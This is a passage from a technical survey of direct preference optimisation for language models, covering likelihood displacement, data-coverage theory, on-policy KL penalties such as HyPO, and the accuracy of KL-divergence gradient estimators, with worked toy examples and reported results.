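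The theorem doesn't explain why training would find a bad policy, because it describes all the optima and gradient descent reaches only some of them. If every response has its own parameter, as the theorem assumes, training from the reference model never changes the scores of unseen responses, so the preferred responses end up with all the probability in the long run.

### How a gradient step frees probability

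Even without shared parameters, unseen responses can gain for a while. Suppose an update raises the preferred response's score by $\delta$ and lowers the dispreferred response's score by the same amount. The softmax then divides by a new total, which multiplies the probability of every unseen response by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi(y_w)(e^{\delta}-1) + \pi(y_l)(e^{-\delta}-1)} \;\approx\; 1 + \delta\,\big[\pi(y_l)-\pi(y_w)\big]$$

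So unseen responses gain as long as the policy finds the dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one. Pushing down a common response frees more probability than the rare preferred response takes up, and the remainder goes to everything else in proportion to its current probability. In this example C and D are unseen:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
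| After the gap reaches 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.013 |
| After the gap reaches 11 | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |

At first, C gains more probability than the preferred response. Both unseen responses grow by 28%, but C was already common, so it accounts for nearly all of their combined gain. This drift is less alarming than a jump to strange outputs, and it is temporary, because past a gap of about 5 the unseen responses fall below their starting probabilities.

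Song and colleagues simulated training without shared features, using 500 responses with rewards drawn at random between −10 and 10. The 10,000 preference pairs covered only half of the responses. The average probability of the unseen half rose during DPO training. Song and colleagues present this as an example of DPO failing to extrapolate.

The reported rise in the unseen responses' probability must depend on some detail of the simulation. If the policy is a softmax over separate scores, starts out uniform and learns by plain gradient steps, each update raises one compared response's score by exactly as much as it lowers another's. The average of those scores stays fixed, so spreading them out can only raise the compared responses' total probability and lower that of the unseen half. An uneven starting policy or a different optimiser could produce the reported rise. Averaging over all the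 unseen responses hides whether the good ones or the bad ones gained.

In the table above, the preferred response never becomes less likely, because it can't when each response has its own score and there is only one preference pair. With a single pair, likelihood displacement can happen only if several responses share parameters.

### Pairs that share most of their words

One explanation links displacement to preference pairs whose two responses are similar. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute this explanation to several earlier papers, some of which point to similar wording and others to similar embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text. Razin and colleagues, for instance, used a simplified model to study how the geometry of the embeddings leads to displacement.

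Fisch and colleagues prove a version of this for a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of a response independently from one distribution and ignores order. Take a vocabulary of four words and a single pair, in which labellers preferred "the cat sat" to "the cat ran". The words "the" and "cat" occur in both responses and cancel out of the gap. Training can therefore widen the gap only by raising the score of "sat" and lowering that of "ran". But a higher score for "sat" makes the word more likely in every position:

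| | "the cat sat" | "the cat ran" | "sat sat sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 75% confident in the preference, $\beta = 1$ | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| 75% confident in the preference, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00002 | $3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.98 |

With $\beta = 0.1$ the model has learned the preference but almost always produces a sentence that no labeller would choose. Fisch and colleagues prove the general pattern, in which probability moves towards sequences made up only of the words whose counts differ most between the two responses, and the preferred response's probability falls most when the two are nearly identical. They note that stopping training early is an awkward remedy, because similar pairs may start to degenerate before the model has learned much from dissimilar ones.

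Their other proposition for this model is only that each step lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. The probability itself can still rise. In the example, it rises to about 0.022 before falling, and with $\beta = 1$ it ends higher than it began.

A real language model takes the preceding words into account, so it can learn to prefer "sat" after "the cat" without repeating it everywhere. The cancellation still applies to any opening that two responses share, because that opening has the same probability in both. Only the text from the first difference onwards can widen the gap between them. How the resulting weight change affects other text depends on the network, and can't be predicted from the bag-of-words model.

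### When displacement helps

Probability that leaves the labelled responses may go to a better response. In Example 6.1, Song and colleagues use the three responses from the end of the previous section, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and a starting probability of one third each. This time labellers compare only the first two responses, and the third is the best.

Suppose the true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The July 2024 version of the paper reverses these weights, which would make the unseen response the worst, but its conclusion requires the order used here.) Labellers prefer the second response to the first about 99% of the time. From enough such comparisons, DPO can learn how much more the second feature is worth than the first, which also determines the third response's reward relative to the others.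 With $\beta = 1$, the three probabilities become 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. Both labelled responses become very unlikely, and users get the best response almost every time.

This is also the best policy under the KL-regularised objective with the true reward, so PPO with a perfect reward model would reach it too, even with a penalty over the full distribution. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, and a method that prevents every such fall would rule out this improvement.

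The example relies on the reward being a weighted sum of the same features that the policy uses, and on having enough repeated comparisons to estimate the strength of the preference as well as its direction. Most importantly, the trend from the first response to the second has to continue to the third. Suppose the second feature measures detail, and the third response is so detailed that nobody finishes reading it, so its true reward is 0. The labels on the first two responses would not change, so training would produce the same policy, but its average reward would be about 0.06, compared with about 2.2 for the reference model.

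A wider penalty would not prevent the failure in that case. A linear reward model trained on the same comparisons would make the same error, and with $\beta = 1$ the closed-form solution would again put 99% of the probability on the third response. The penalty limits how far a given reward can move the policy, whether or not the reward is right.

Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 100 responses described by 16 features. The 10,000 preference pairs came from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method, the average log probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose. The true reward was again linear in the features, so the simulation confirms that extrapolation works when its assumptions hold, but it does not show how often they hold for language models.

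### A few tokens account for much of the fall

Im and colleagues suggest that developers can use DPO successfully despite displacement because it is spread unevenly over a response. An even spread would probably make the model write worse. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared the log probability of each token before and after training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, while the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by around 10.

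They also give counts for two other models, treating any token whose log probability fell by more than 2 as an outlier. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of about 59,000 tokens were outliers, with an average fall of 4.1. In OLMo-7B-SFT, 1.8% of about 55,000 tokens were outliers, with an average fall of 5.9. The outliers account for about 68% of the net fall in log probability in both models. Some concentration is inevitable because outliers are defined by their large falls, but the other tokens fell by only 0.1 on average in Mistral and 0.05 in OLMo. Many of the outliers were ordinary tokens such as full stops, line breaks, "the" and "and".

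A fall of 10 in a single token's log probability makes the whole response 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write all the other words. The probability may then go to a response that differs only by a line break or a synonym. Such a response is mathematically "unseen", though a reader would hardly notice the difference. The outlier counts mean that much of the displacement researchers have measured could be harmless, though they don't show where the probability went.

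Unlikely tokens receive larger updates than likely ones, but the difference is much smaller than Im and colleagues suggest. They attribute the outliers to the gradient, writing that a token's contribution is inversely proportional to its probability, so very unlikely tokens dominate. In a softmax, however, the derivative of a token's probability also shrinks with that probability, which mostly cancels the inverse dependence. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, which is 0.01 for a token at 99% and almost exactly 1 for a token at one in ten million. The unlikely token's update is therefore about a hundred times larger, rather than the roughly ten million times that inverse proportionality would imply.

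### Holding the compared responses in place

Several methods address displacement directly by adding to the DPO loss a term that depends only on the compared responses. They need no samples from the policy and little extra computation. In the formulas below, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term.

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), protects the preferred response. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the method puts a penalty inside the logistic function:

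$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l) - \lambda\max(0,\,-h_w)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, and grows as its probability falls below that level. The penalty does not limit how far the dispreferred response's probability can fall.

C2-DPO, the method of Asadi and colleagues, ties the two responses together. Its general constraint is

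$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_w)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)=\varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)$$

for some monotonic function $\varphi$. The right-hand side never changes, so if one response becomes less likely the other has to become more likely. Asadi and colleagues prove that a policy which satisfies this constraint and also reaches the DPO target must raise the preferred response and lower the dispreferred one. In practice they penalise violations instead of forbidding them. One version takes $\varphi$ to be the logarithm and adds $\lambda(h_w+h_l)^2$ to the loss, which keeps the two implicit rewards close to equal and opposite. Another uses the probabilities themselves and adds

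$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

The authors trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare answers to 200 held-out prompts, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. All four versions they tried (each function with a squared or an absolute penalty) beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. The logarithmic version also beat DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and beat DPO when they trained a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model.

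Im and colleagues start from the same penalty on the total probability. They replace each response's probability $\pi(y)$ by $\pi(y)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, because the probability of a whole response varies greatly with its length and with small changes in the probability of each token. Their method, N-DPO, also length-normalises the DPO part of the loss. The table gives the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4's with a correction for length.

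| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, starting model | 18.17% | 18.84% | 4.50% |
| Win rate, DPO | 23.66% | 21.72% | 8.96% |
| Win rate, N-DPO | 25.48% | 24.97% | 9.88% |
| Win rate, DPO-Positive | 18.22% | 15.92% | 4.42% |
| Change on other tests, DPO | −2.80 | −3.25 | −1.58 |
| Change on other tests, N-DPO | −0.98 | +3.04 | +0.72 |
| Change on other tests, DPO-Positive | +0.81 | +1.38 | +1.28 |

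N-DPO improves on DPO in every column. The abstract reports a gain of over 20% in Llama's win rate, but these scores give 15%. Only part of the gain comes from the penalty, which added between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points when Im and colleagues compared N-DPO with a version that kept the length normalisation but set $\lambda$ to zero.

The win-rate gains are also less closely linked to preventing displacement than the method's motivation implies. For Llama, the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO. For the other two models, the average token's likelihood fell further under N-DPO than under DPO, by 0.48 against 0.30 for Mistral and by 0.38 against 0.16 for OLMo. This may be because the N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, but the win rates still rose. Results were mixed when Im and colleagues added the penalty to SimPO, a direct preference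 loss with no reference model. On OLMo, the win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but the average on the other tests dropped to 4.8 points below the starting model's.

DPO-Positive did well on the other tests, but it barely changed the win rates for Mistral and OLMo and lowered Llama's. At the settings used, the penalty may have kept the models close to where they started. Both unfavourable comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, so they are weak evidence against DPO-Positive in general.

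### What a fixed total leaves open

Im and colleagues illustrate their penalty with three responses, two of them compared and one unseen. If the compared pair keeps its total of 0.7, the unseen response has to keep its 0.3. With two unseen responses the argument no longer works. In the earlier four-response example, A and B start with a total of 0.80. Here is a policy that keeps it:

| | A | B | C | D |
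|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Policy with the same total for A and B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

The DPO loss is as low as for the well-behaved policy 1, and the penalty on the total is zero. Yet D, which the reference model gave 1% of the time, now appears 20% of the time. Fixing the total probability of the compared responses leaves 0.20 for the unseen ones, which can be divided among them in any way. The logarithmic version of C2-DPO fixes the product of the two compared responses' probabilities instead of their total. In this example, that would give A 0.69 and B 0.23, leaving 0.08 to be split between C and D in any proportion.

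For real responses the cap is too loose to matter. If every token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. Two such responses make up a negligible part of the distribution before and after training, and unseen responses have practically all the rest. Length normalisation loosens the link further, because the normalised values are not probabilities and don't add up to one across responses. If the typical token probability in both responses falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the normalised values used in the penalty fall by 2%, while the actual probability of each response falls by a factor of 57.

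None of these penalties measures the probability of a response like D, however often the model gives it, so they can restrain unseen responses only through the network's shared weights. Preventing the likelihood of the labelled answers from falling may also make it harder for training to lower the likelihood of similar answers outside the dataset, which would leave less probability for very different ones. This is plausible and would fit the N-DPO results, but $\beta$ already provides the same kind of indirect restraint.

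## Data coverage, and a penalty computed on the model's own samples

The most direct way to find out how often a model gives a response like D is to sample responses from it during training. Song and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that does this and adds a penalty computed on those responses. They justify it in terms of coverage, the extent to which the responses a dataset was drawn from include those a trained policy might produce.

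### Two definitions of coverage

Suppose the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Global coverage holds if there is a finite constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

One possible policy always gives the reference model's least likely response, so the smallest such constant is one divided by that response's probability. In the four-response example, the reference model gives D 1% of the time, so the constant is 100. If the reference model never gives a particular response, no constant is large enough and global coverage fails.

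Local KL-ball coverage applies the same requirement only to policies near the reference model, meaning those whose average reverse KL is at most some limit $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. In the four-response example, a policy within a limit of 0.1 can give D at most about 8% of the time, so the constant is about 8. With a limit of 1, the constant is about 36.

For real language models, the size of the coverage constant matters more than whether one exists. These models give nearly every response some probability, so global coverage usually holds in theory. But the $10^{94}$ possible responses of twenty tokens have a total probability of at most one, so the least likely has probability at most $10^{-94}$ and the constant is at least $10^{94}$.

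### A nearly perfect fit with an infinite divergence

Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show what can happen to DPO without global coverage. The reference model produces only the first two. In this version of the example, $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards of those two responses are $\log 3$ and zero.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
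| Best KL-regularised policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A possible DPO policy | 0.7425 | 0.2475 | 0.0100 |

If we add back the constant $\beta\log Z$ that DPO cancels, the DPO policy's implicit rewards are each 0.01 too low. The average squared error over the reference model's responses is then 0.0001, an excellent fit. But each of the two probabilities is $e^{-0.01}$ times what it should be, and the missing 1% must go to $y_3$. Because the reference model never produces $y_3$, the reverse KL is infinite and the KL-regularised objective is minus infinity. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error in the implicit rewards would leave 9.5% for $y_3$.

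Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, so the DPO loss equals that of the best policy, as with policies 1 and 2 in the four-response example. Counterexamples in previous papers relied on large errors in the learned reward or on judges who always agree, but this one does not depend on either.

The proposition shows only that such a policy exists among those that fit the data well, not that training would find one. The reverse KL is also infinite only because the reference model's probability for $y_3$ in the table is exactly zero. If that probability were $10^{-50}$, the DPO policy's reverse KL would be about 1.2, compared with 0.13 for the best policy. Users would still get $y_3$ only once in a hundred times, and unless it was a terrible answer, average quality would barely change.

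### From an accurate reward to a good policy

Song and colleagues also prove how well each method does when coverage holds. Let $J(\pi)$ be the KL-regularised objective under the true reward $r^*$, let $\hat r$ be a learned reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for $\hat r$. For DPO, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Because $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ when $\hat r$ supplies the rewards, any shortfall under the true reward must come from errors in $\hat r$:

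$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big]$$

These averages run over responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, but training data from the reference model can only make the error small over the reference model's own responses. Coverage connects the two. If neither policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, the average squared error over pairs of responses can grow by at most a factor of $C^2$. With $\varepsilon$ for the average squared error under the reference model, taking the square root gives

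$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = O\big(C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The DPO loss sets no limit on how far $\hat\pi$ can be from the reference model, so the theorem for DPO has to use the global constant. For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The log ratio of the RLHF policy is $\hat r/\beta - \log Z$. Its first term is at most $R'/\beta$, and $\log Z$ is at least the average of $\hat r/\beta$ under the reference model, which is no lower than $-R'/\beta$. Therefore

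$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

and the theorem for RLHF can use the local constant with this limit. That constant is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse. Song and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why online methods often beat DPO, particularly when the preference data lack variety.

The advantage may be small at realistic settings. With $R' = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the limit on the reverse KL is 200. A policy within that limit could give, more than 90% of the time, a response that has probability $10^{-94}$ under the reference model. The local constant would then be almost as large as the global one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially with the divergence, but assume that it is reasonably small.

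### What the bounded reward contributes

The counterexample also applies to RLHF if the learned reward has no bound. Song and colleagues note that if a reward model rated $y_3$ high enough, the RLHF policy would output it nearly every time. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's rewards. DPO's implicit reward, a log ratio, has no natural bound.

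Clipping helps only if the bound is small compared with $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ with probability $10^{-50}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward 5.8 units above the rest makes $y_3$ as likely as all the other responses together, and clipping rewards to between −5 and 5 still allows that difference. In general, if rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy can make a response at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. This factor is about 7 when $R'$ and $\beta$ are both 1, but about $10^{87}$ when $R' = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

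The two theorems also do not compare DPO and RLHF on equal terms, since only RLHF has a bound on reverse KL. Song and colleagues prove that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if training rejected every policy with a reverse KL above $2R'/\beta$. In the theory, the difference therefore comes from the limit on divergence, and a separate reward model is just one way to impose it.

Other algorithms require even less data coverage. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning (2023)* proves that covering the target policy alone can be enough. According to Song and colleagues, the paper's algorithm relies on explicit pessimism (assuming the worst about rewards the data leave uncertain) and requires too much computation to use with language models.

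### A more favourable result for offline losses

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) prove a guarantee for DPO, IPO and several related losses. It also requires the data to cover only one policy, the one that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO, this is the best KL-regularised policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Coverage here means that errors in the learned log probabilities, after subtracting each prompt's average, are at most a constant factor larger on that policy's responses than on the dataset's.

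This does not contradict the three-response example, partly because Agarwal and colleagues assume every log probability lies within a fixed range, which excludes responses with zero probability. They also measure success differently, by bounding $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which averages over the benchmark's responses. In the three-response example this is only 0.01, because the DPO policy gives each good response 99% as often as it should. Song and colleagues' objective averages over the learned policy's own responses, including $y_3$, so it rates the same policy as infinitely bad even though the policy gives $y_3$ only 1% of the time.

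The guarantee also depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss rises as the gap between the two log ratios moves away from its best value. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so a policy can have a nearly optimal loss and still be far from the benchmark. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a 770-million-parameter T5 model trained to summarise Reddit posts, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with those of the starting model. DPO improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO improved at a similar rate and stayed good. In the final batch, the average gap was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The log probabilities of both responses in each pair fell sharply under DPO and mildly under IPO.

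IPO has no penalty on unseen responses either, so limiting the gap was apparently enough to prevent the collapse in this case. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to the missing full-distribution penalty may instead come from DPO continuing to widen the gap. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$ and IPO used $\beta = 0.5$, but Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each and found that 0.1 worked best for DPO.

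### Adding an on-policy penalty to DPO

Rejecting every policy that is too far from the reference model is impractical, so Song and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

The right limit depends on $R'$, which nobody knows, so developers choose the weight $\lambda$ by experiment. Each training step goes as follows.

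1. Take a batch of labelled preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Take prompts from the dataset and generate responses to them with the current policy. These need no labels.
3. For each new response, compute its log ratio $h = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and then the penalty term $\mathrm{sg}[h]\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.
4. Add $\lambda$ times the average penalty term to the DPO loss and update the weights to reduce the total.

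The "sg" in step 3 stands for stop-gradient, which means the software treats $h$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient of the penalty term is then $h\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which on average equals the gradient of the reverse KL. If a response has become much more likely than under the reference model, $h$ is large and positive, and the update makes the response less likely. Without the stop-gradient, the software would also differentiate $h$, which would add $\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ to the gradient and push the model towards more random output in general.

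To reduce noise, Song and colleagues generate two responses for each prompt and subtract each one's log ratio from the other's before multiplying. In effect, the squared-gap penalty that Tang and colleagues found in the DPO loss then applies to fresh responses as well as stored ones.

The penalty weight in the summarisation experiments was only 0.0001, so at a reverse KL of 45 the penalty would add 0.0045 to a loss that starts at 0.69. A weak penalty may still have a large effect because the DPO loss does little to prevent changes in the model's output distribution outside the preference pairs.

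HyPO uses fresh responses only to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and does not collect judgements of their quality. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies an alternative that requires more labelling, in which training also collects preferences between the current policy's responses. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that with large enough batches each update improves the coverage of the next round of data, so the comparisons become more informative as training proceeds.

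### Why differentiating an estimate can give the wrong gradient

Averaging $h$ over the sampled responses gives a correct estimate of the reverse KL, but having software differentiate that average without the stop-gradient trick gives the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the divergence depends on the weights in two ways, because the weights determine both each response's log ratio and which responses the policy generates. The software accounts only for the effect on the log ratio, since a sampled response enters the calculation as a fixed string of tokens.

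The consequences differ between three common estimates. The table shows what each gives when averaged over many samples from the policy.

| Estimate from one response | Average value | Average gradient if the software differentiates it |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| $h + e^{-h} - 1$ | Reverse KL | Gradient of the forward KL |
| $\frac12 h^2$ | Close to the reverse KL when the two models are similar | Gradient of the reverse KL |

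The gradient of $h$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which always averages to zero over the policy's own responses. A developer who uses this gradient adds noise to training but applies no penalty.

The estimate in the middle row adds $e^{-h}-1$ to $h$. This term averages zero, but when the software differentiates it, the result is $-(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Averaging that over the policy's responses is the same as averaging $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's, which gives the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation incidental because it comes entirely from a term that developers add only to reduce noise. The squared estimate in the last row is wrong on average as a measure of the divergence but gives the right gradient.

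The difference between the forward KL and the reverse KL matters most for strange outputs. In the three-response toy example from the first section, the policy raised the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.2. If each response has its own score, the reverse KL pushes C's score down with a gradient of 0.88, and the forward KL with a gradient of 0.20. If the reference model had produced C one time in a million, the reverse KL's gradient would be about 2.0 and the forward KL's still 0.20, so the forward KL pushes down a nearly impossible response barely harder than a rare one.

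Tang and Munos found that the mistake made little difference while the policy stayed close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a small penalty, the estimate with the extra term gave about the same reward as a correct gradient at each level of divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, the correct gradient reduced the divergence but the incorrect one barely reduced it.

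They say these problems might affect projects including the open-source training libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and published pseudocode for GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Comedy of Estimators (2025)* reaches similar conclusions. It also points out that $h$ works correctly when developers subtract it from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number. The estimate with the extra term gives a biased gradient either way.

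Another common error is to ignore how an early token affects what follows. The divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over text that the policy generates. Many implementations compute a gradient for each token separately and add them up, which leaves this effect out. For instance, an unusual opening word may add little to the divergence itself but lead to a paragraph that the reference model would almost never write. In the imitation experiment, the policy approached the larger model faster when Tang and Munos accounted for these later effects. HyPO's implementation avoids both errors because it uses the stop-gradient form and applies it to the log ratio of the whole response.

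### How noisy the estimates are

An estimate that is right on average may still be far off in any one batch. The extra term in $h + e^{-h} - 1$ should reduce this error, and it did in small simulations by Tang and Munos, but it can increase the error when the policy has moved far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives some response 40% of the time and the trained policy gives it only once in 10,000. When that response is sampled, $e^{-h}$ is 4,000. Most batches miss the response and underestimate the divergence, and the occasional batch that includes it greatly overestimates the divergence.

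Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured this with a version of GPT-2 they trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They generated 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The true divergence was about 6.76.

| Estimate | Mean and standard deviation, one response per prompt | Mean and standard deviation, ten responses per prompt |
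|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| $h + e^{-h} - 1$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact sum over next tokens | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The estimate meant to reduce noise had a standard deviation about sixteen times that of plain $h$. Its mean was also too low, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability.

The last row is the estimator that Amini and colleagues propose. It calculates the exact divergence at each position from the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so only the preceding text is sampled. It is never negative, its variance is never higher than that of $h$, and it needs no extra generated text. Going from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, which has about the same effect as doubling the number of samples.

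They also used the corresponding gradient in RLHF. Over five repeated runs, the final reward and divergence varied much less than with the ordinary gradient. They then trained 18 models with each gradient, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the less noisy gradient. The experiment suggests that the quality of the estimate affects how well a full-distribution penalty works in practice, though GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and sentiment is an easy target.

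### The cost of generating responses

HyPO needs about as much memory as DPO because it uses no reward model and, unlike PPO, doesn't train a second network to predict future rewards. Song and colleagues' run times don't support their abstract's claim that HyPO also preserves DPO's computational efficiency. For summaries of at most 53 tokens, DPO took one to two hours on four GPUs and HyPO took four to five. For general chat, where responses are longer, DPO took three hours on eight larger GPUs and HyPO took eighteen.

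### What HyPO achieved

In a 2024 paper, Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models, both small by current standards, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries from each model. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
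| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The penalty clearly reduced the divergence, by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one. The evidence that it improved quality is weaker. The larger model's win rate rose by about six points, well beyond the variation between seeds. The smaller model's win rate rose by about four points, but this is only around twice the standard error, which is not convincing with three seeds. The larger model's gain in reward model score is within the noise.

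All these runs used $\beta = 0.05$. A larger $\beta$ would probably have reduced DPO's divergence too, as it did for Asadi and colleagues, but Song and colleagues did not test whether it would have worked as well as the on-policy penalty. The results therefore support adding the penalty at this setting, but a developer might get the same benefit with less compute by tuning $\beta$ instead.

PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on this task. Song and colleagues infer that their theory may not explain all the gains from online RLHF, and suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

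In another experiment, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes through the data instead of one. On 300 validation prompts, HyPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did. They plotted only the divergence for this run, so the experiment shows that the penalty limits drift during long training, but not that the summaries were better.

For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

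| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.10 | 26.0% | 25.3% | 65.07 |
| DPO | 7.75 | 28.4% | 30.9% | 65.34 |
| HyPO | 8.09 | 30.7% | 32.2% | 65.51 |

On MT-Bench, HyPO did no better than the untrained model and only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. It beat both models on AlpacaEval, but its run also included a length penalty, which the DPO run did not. The penalty added 0.02 per token to the log ratio, or 4 for a 200-token response. Some of the gain, especially in the length-controlled score, may come from this penalty. The chat results are also reported without any spread over seeds, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are noise.

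Independent replications are hard to find. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization (2026)* also reports gains over DPO for a method called HyPO, but this is a different algorithm. It changes how the loss uses the reference model, so its results are not evidence for the on-policy penalty.

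## Penalties on unseen responses that need no sampling from the model in training

HyPO generates new text at every training step, and for general chat it took six times as long as DPO. Other methods try to penalise unseen responses using only text that exists before training begins. Their success depends on where that text comes from, and some of them end up penalising only the labelled responses.

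### The part of the DPO loss that needs no labels

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start by splitting the DPO loss in two. For one pair, let $z$ be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Then

$$-\log\sigma(z) = -\frac{z}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(z)\big) + \log 2$$

The KL divergence here is between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$. Swapping the labels on the two responses reverses the sign of $-z/2$ but leaves the KL term unchanged. The KL term is therefore a regulariser that needs no label, and it pulls the two implicit rewards together. For small $z$ it is about $z^2/8$, the squared penalty that Tang and colleagues found by expanding the loss.

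Now suppose that judges had compared every pair of responses that a distribution $\mu$ could produce. The average DPO loss would have the same gradient as

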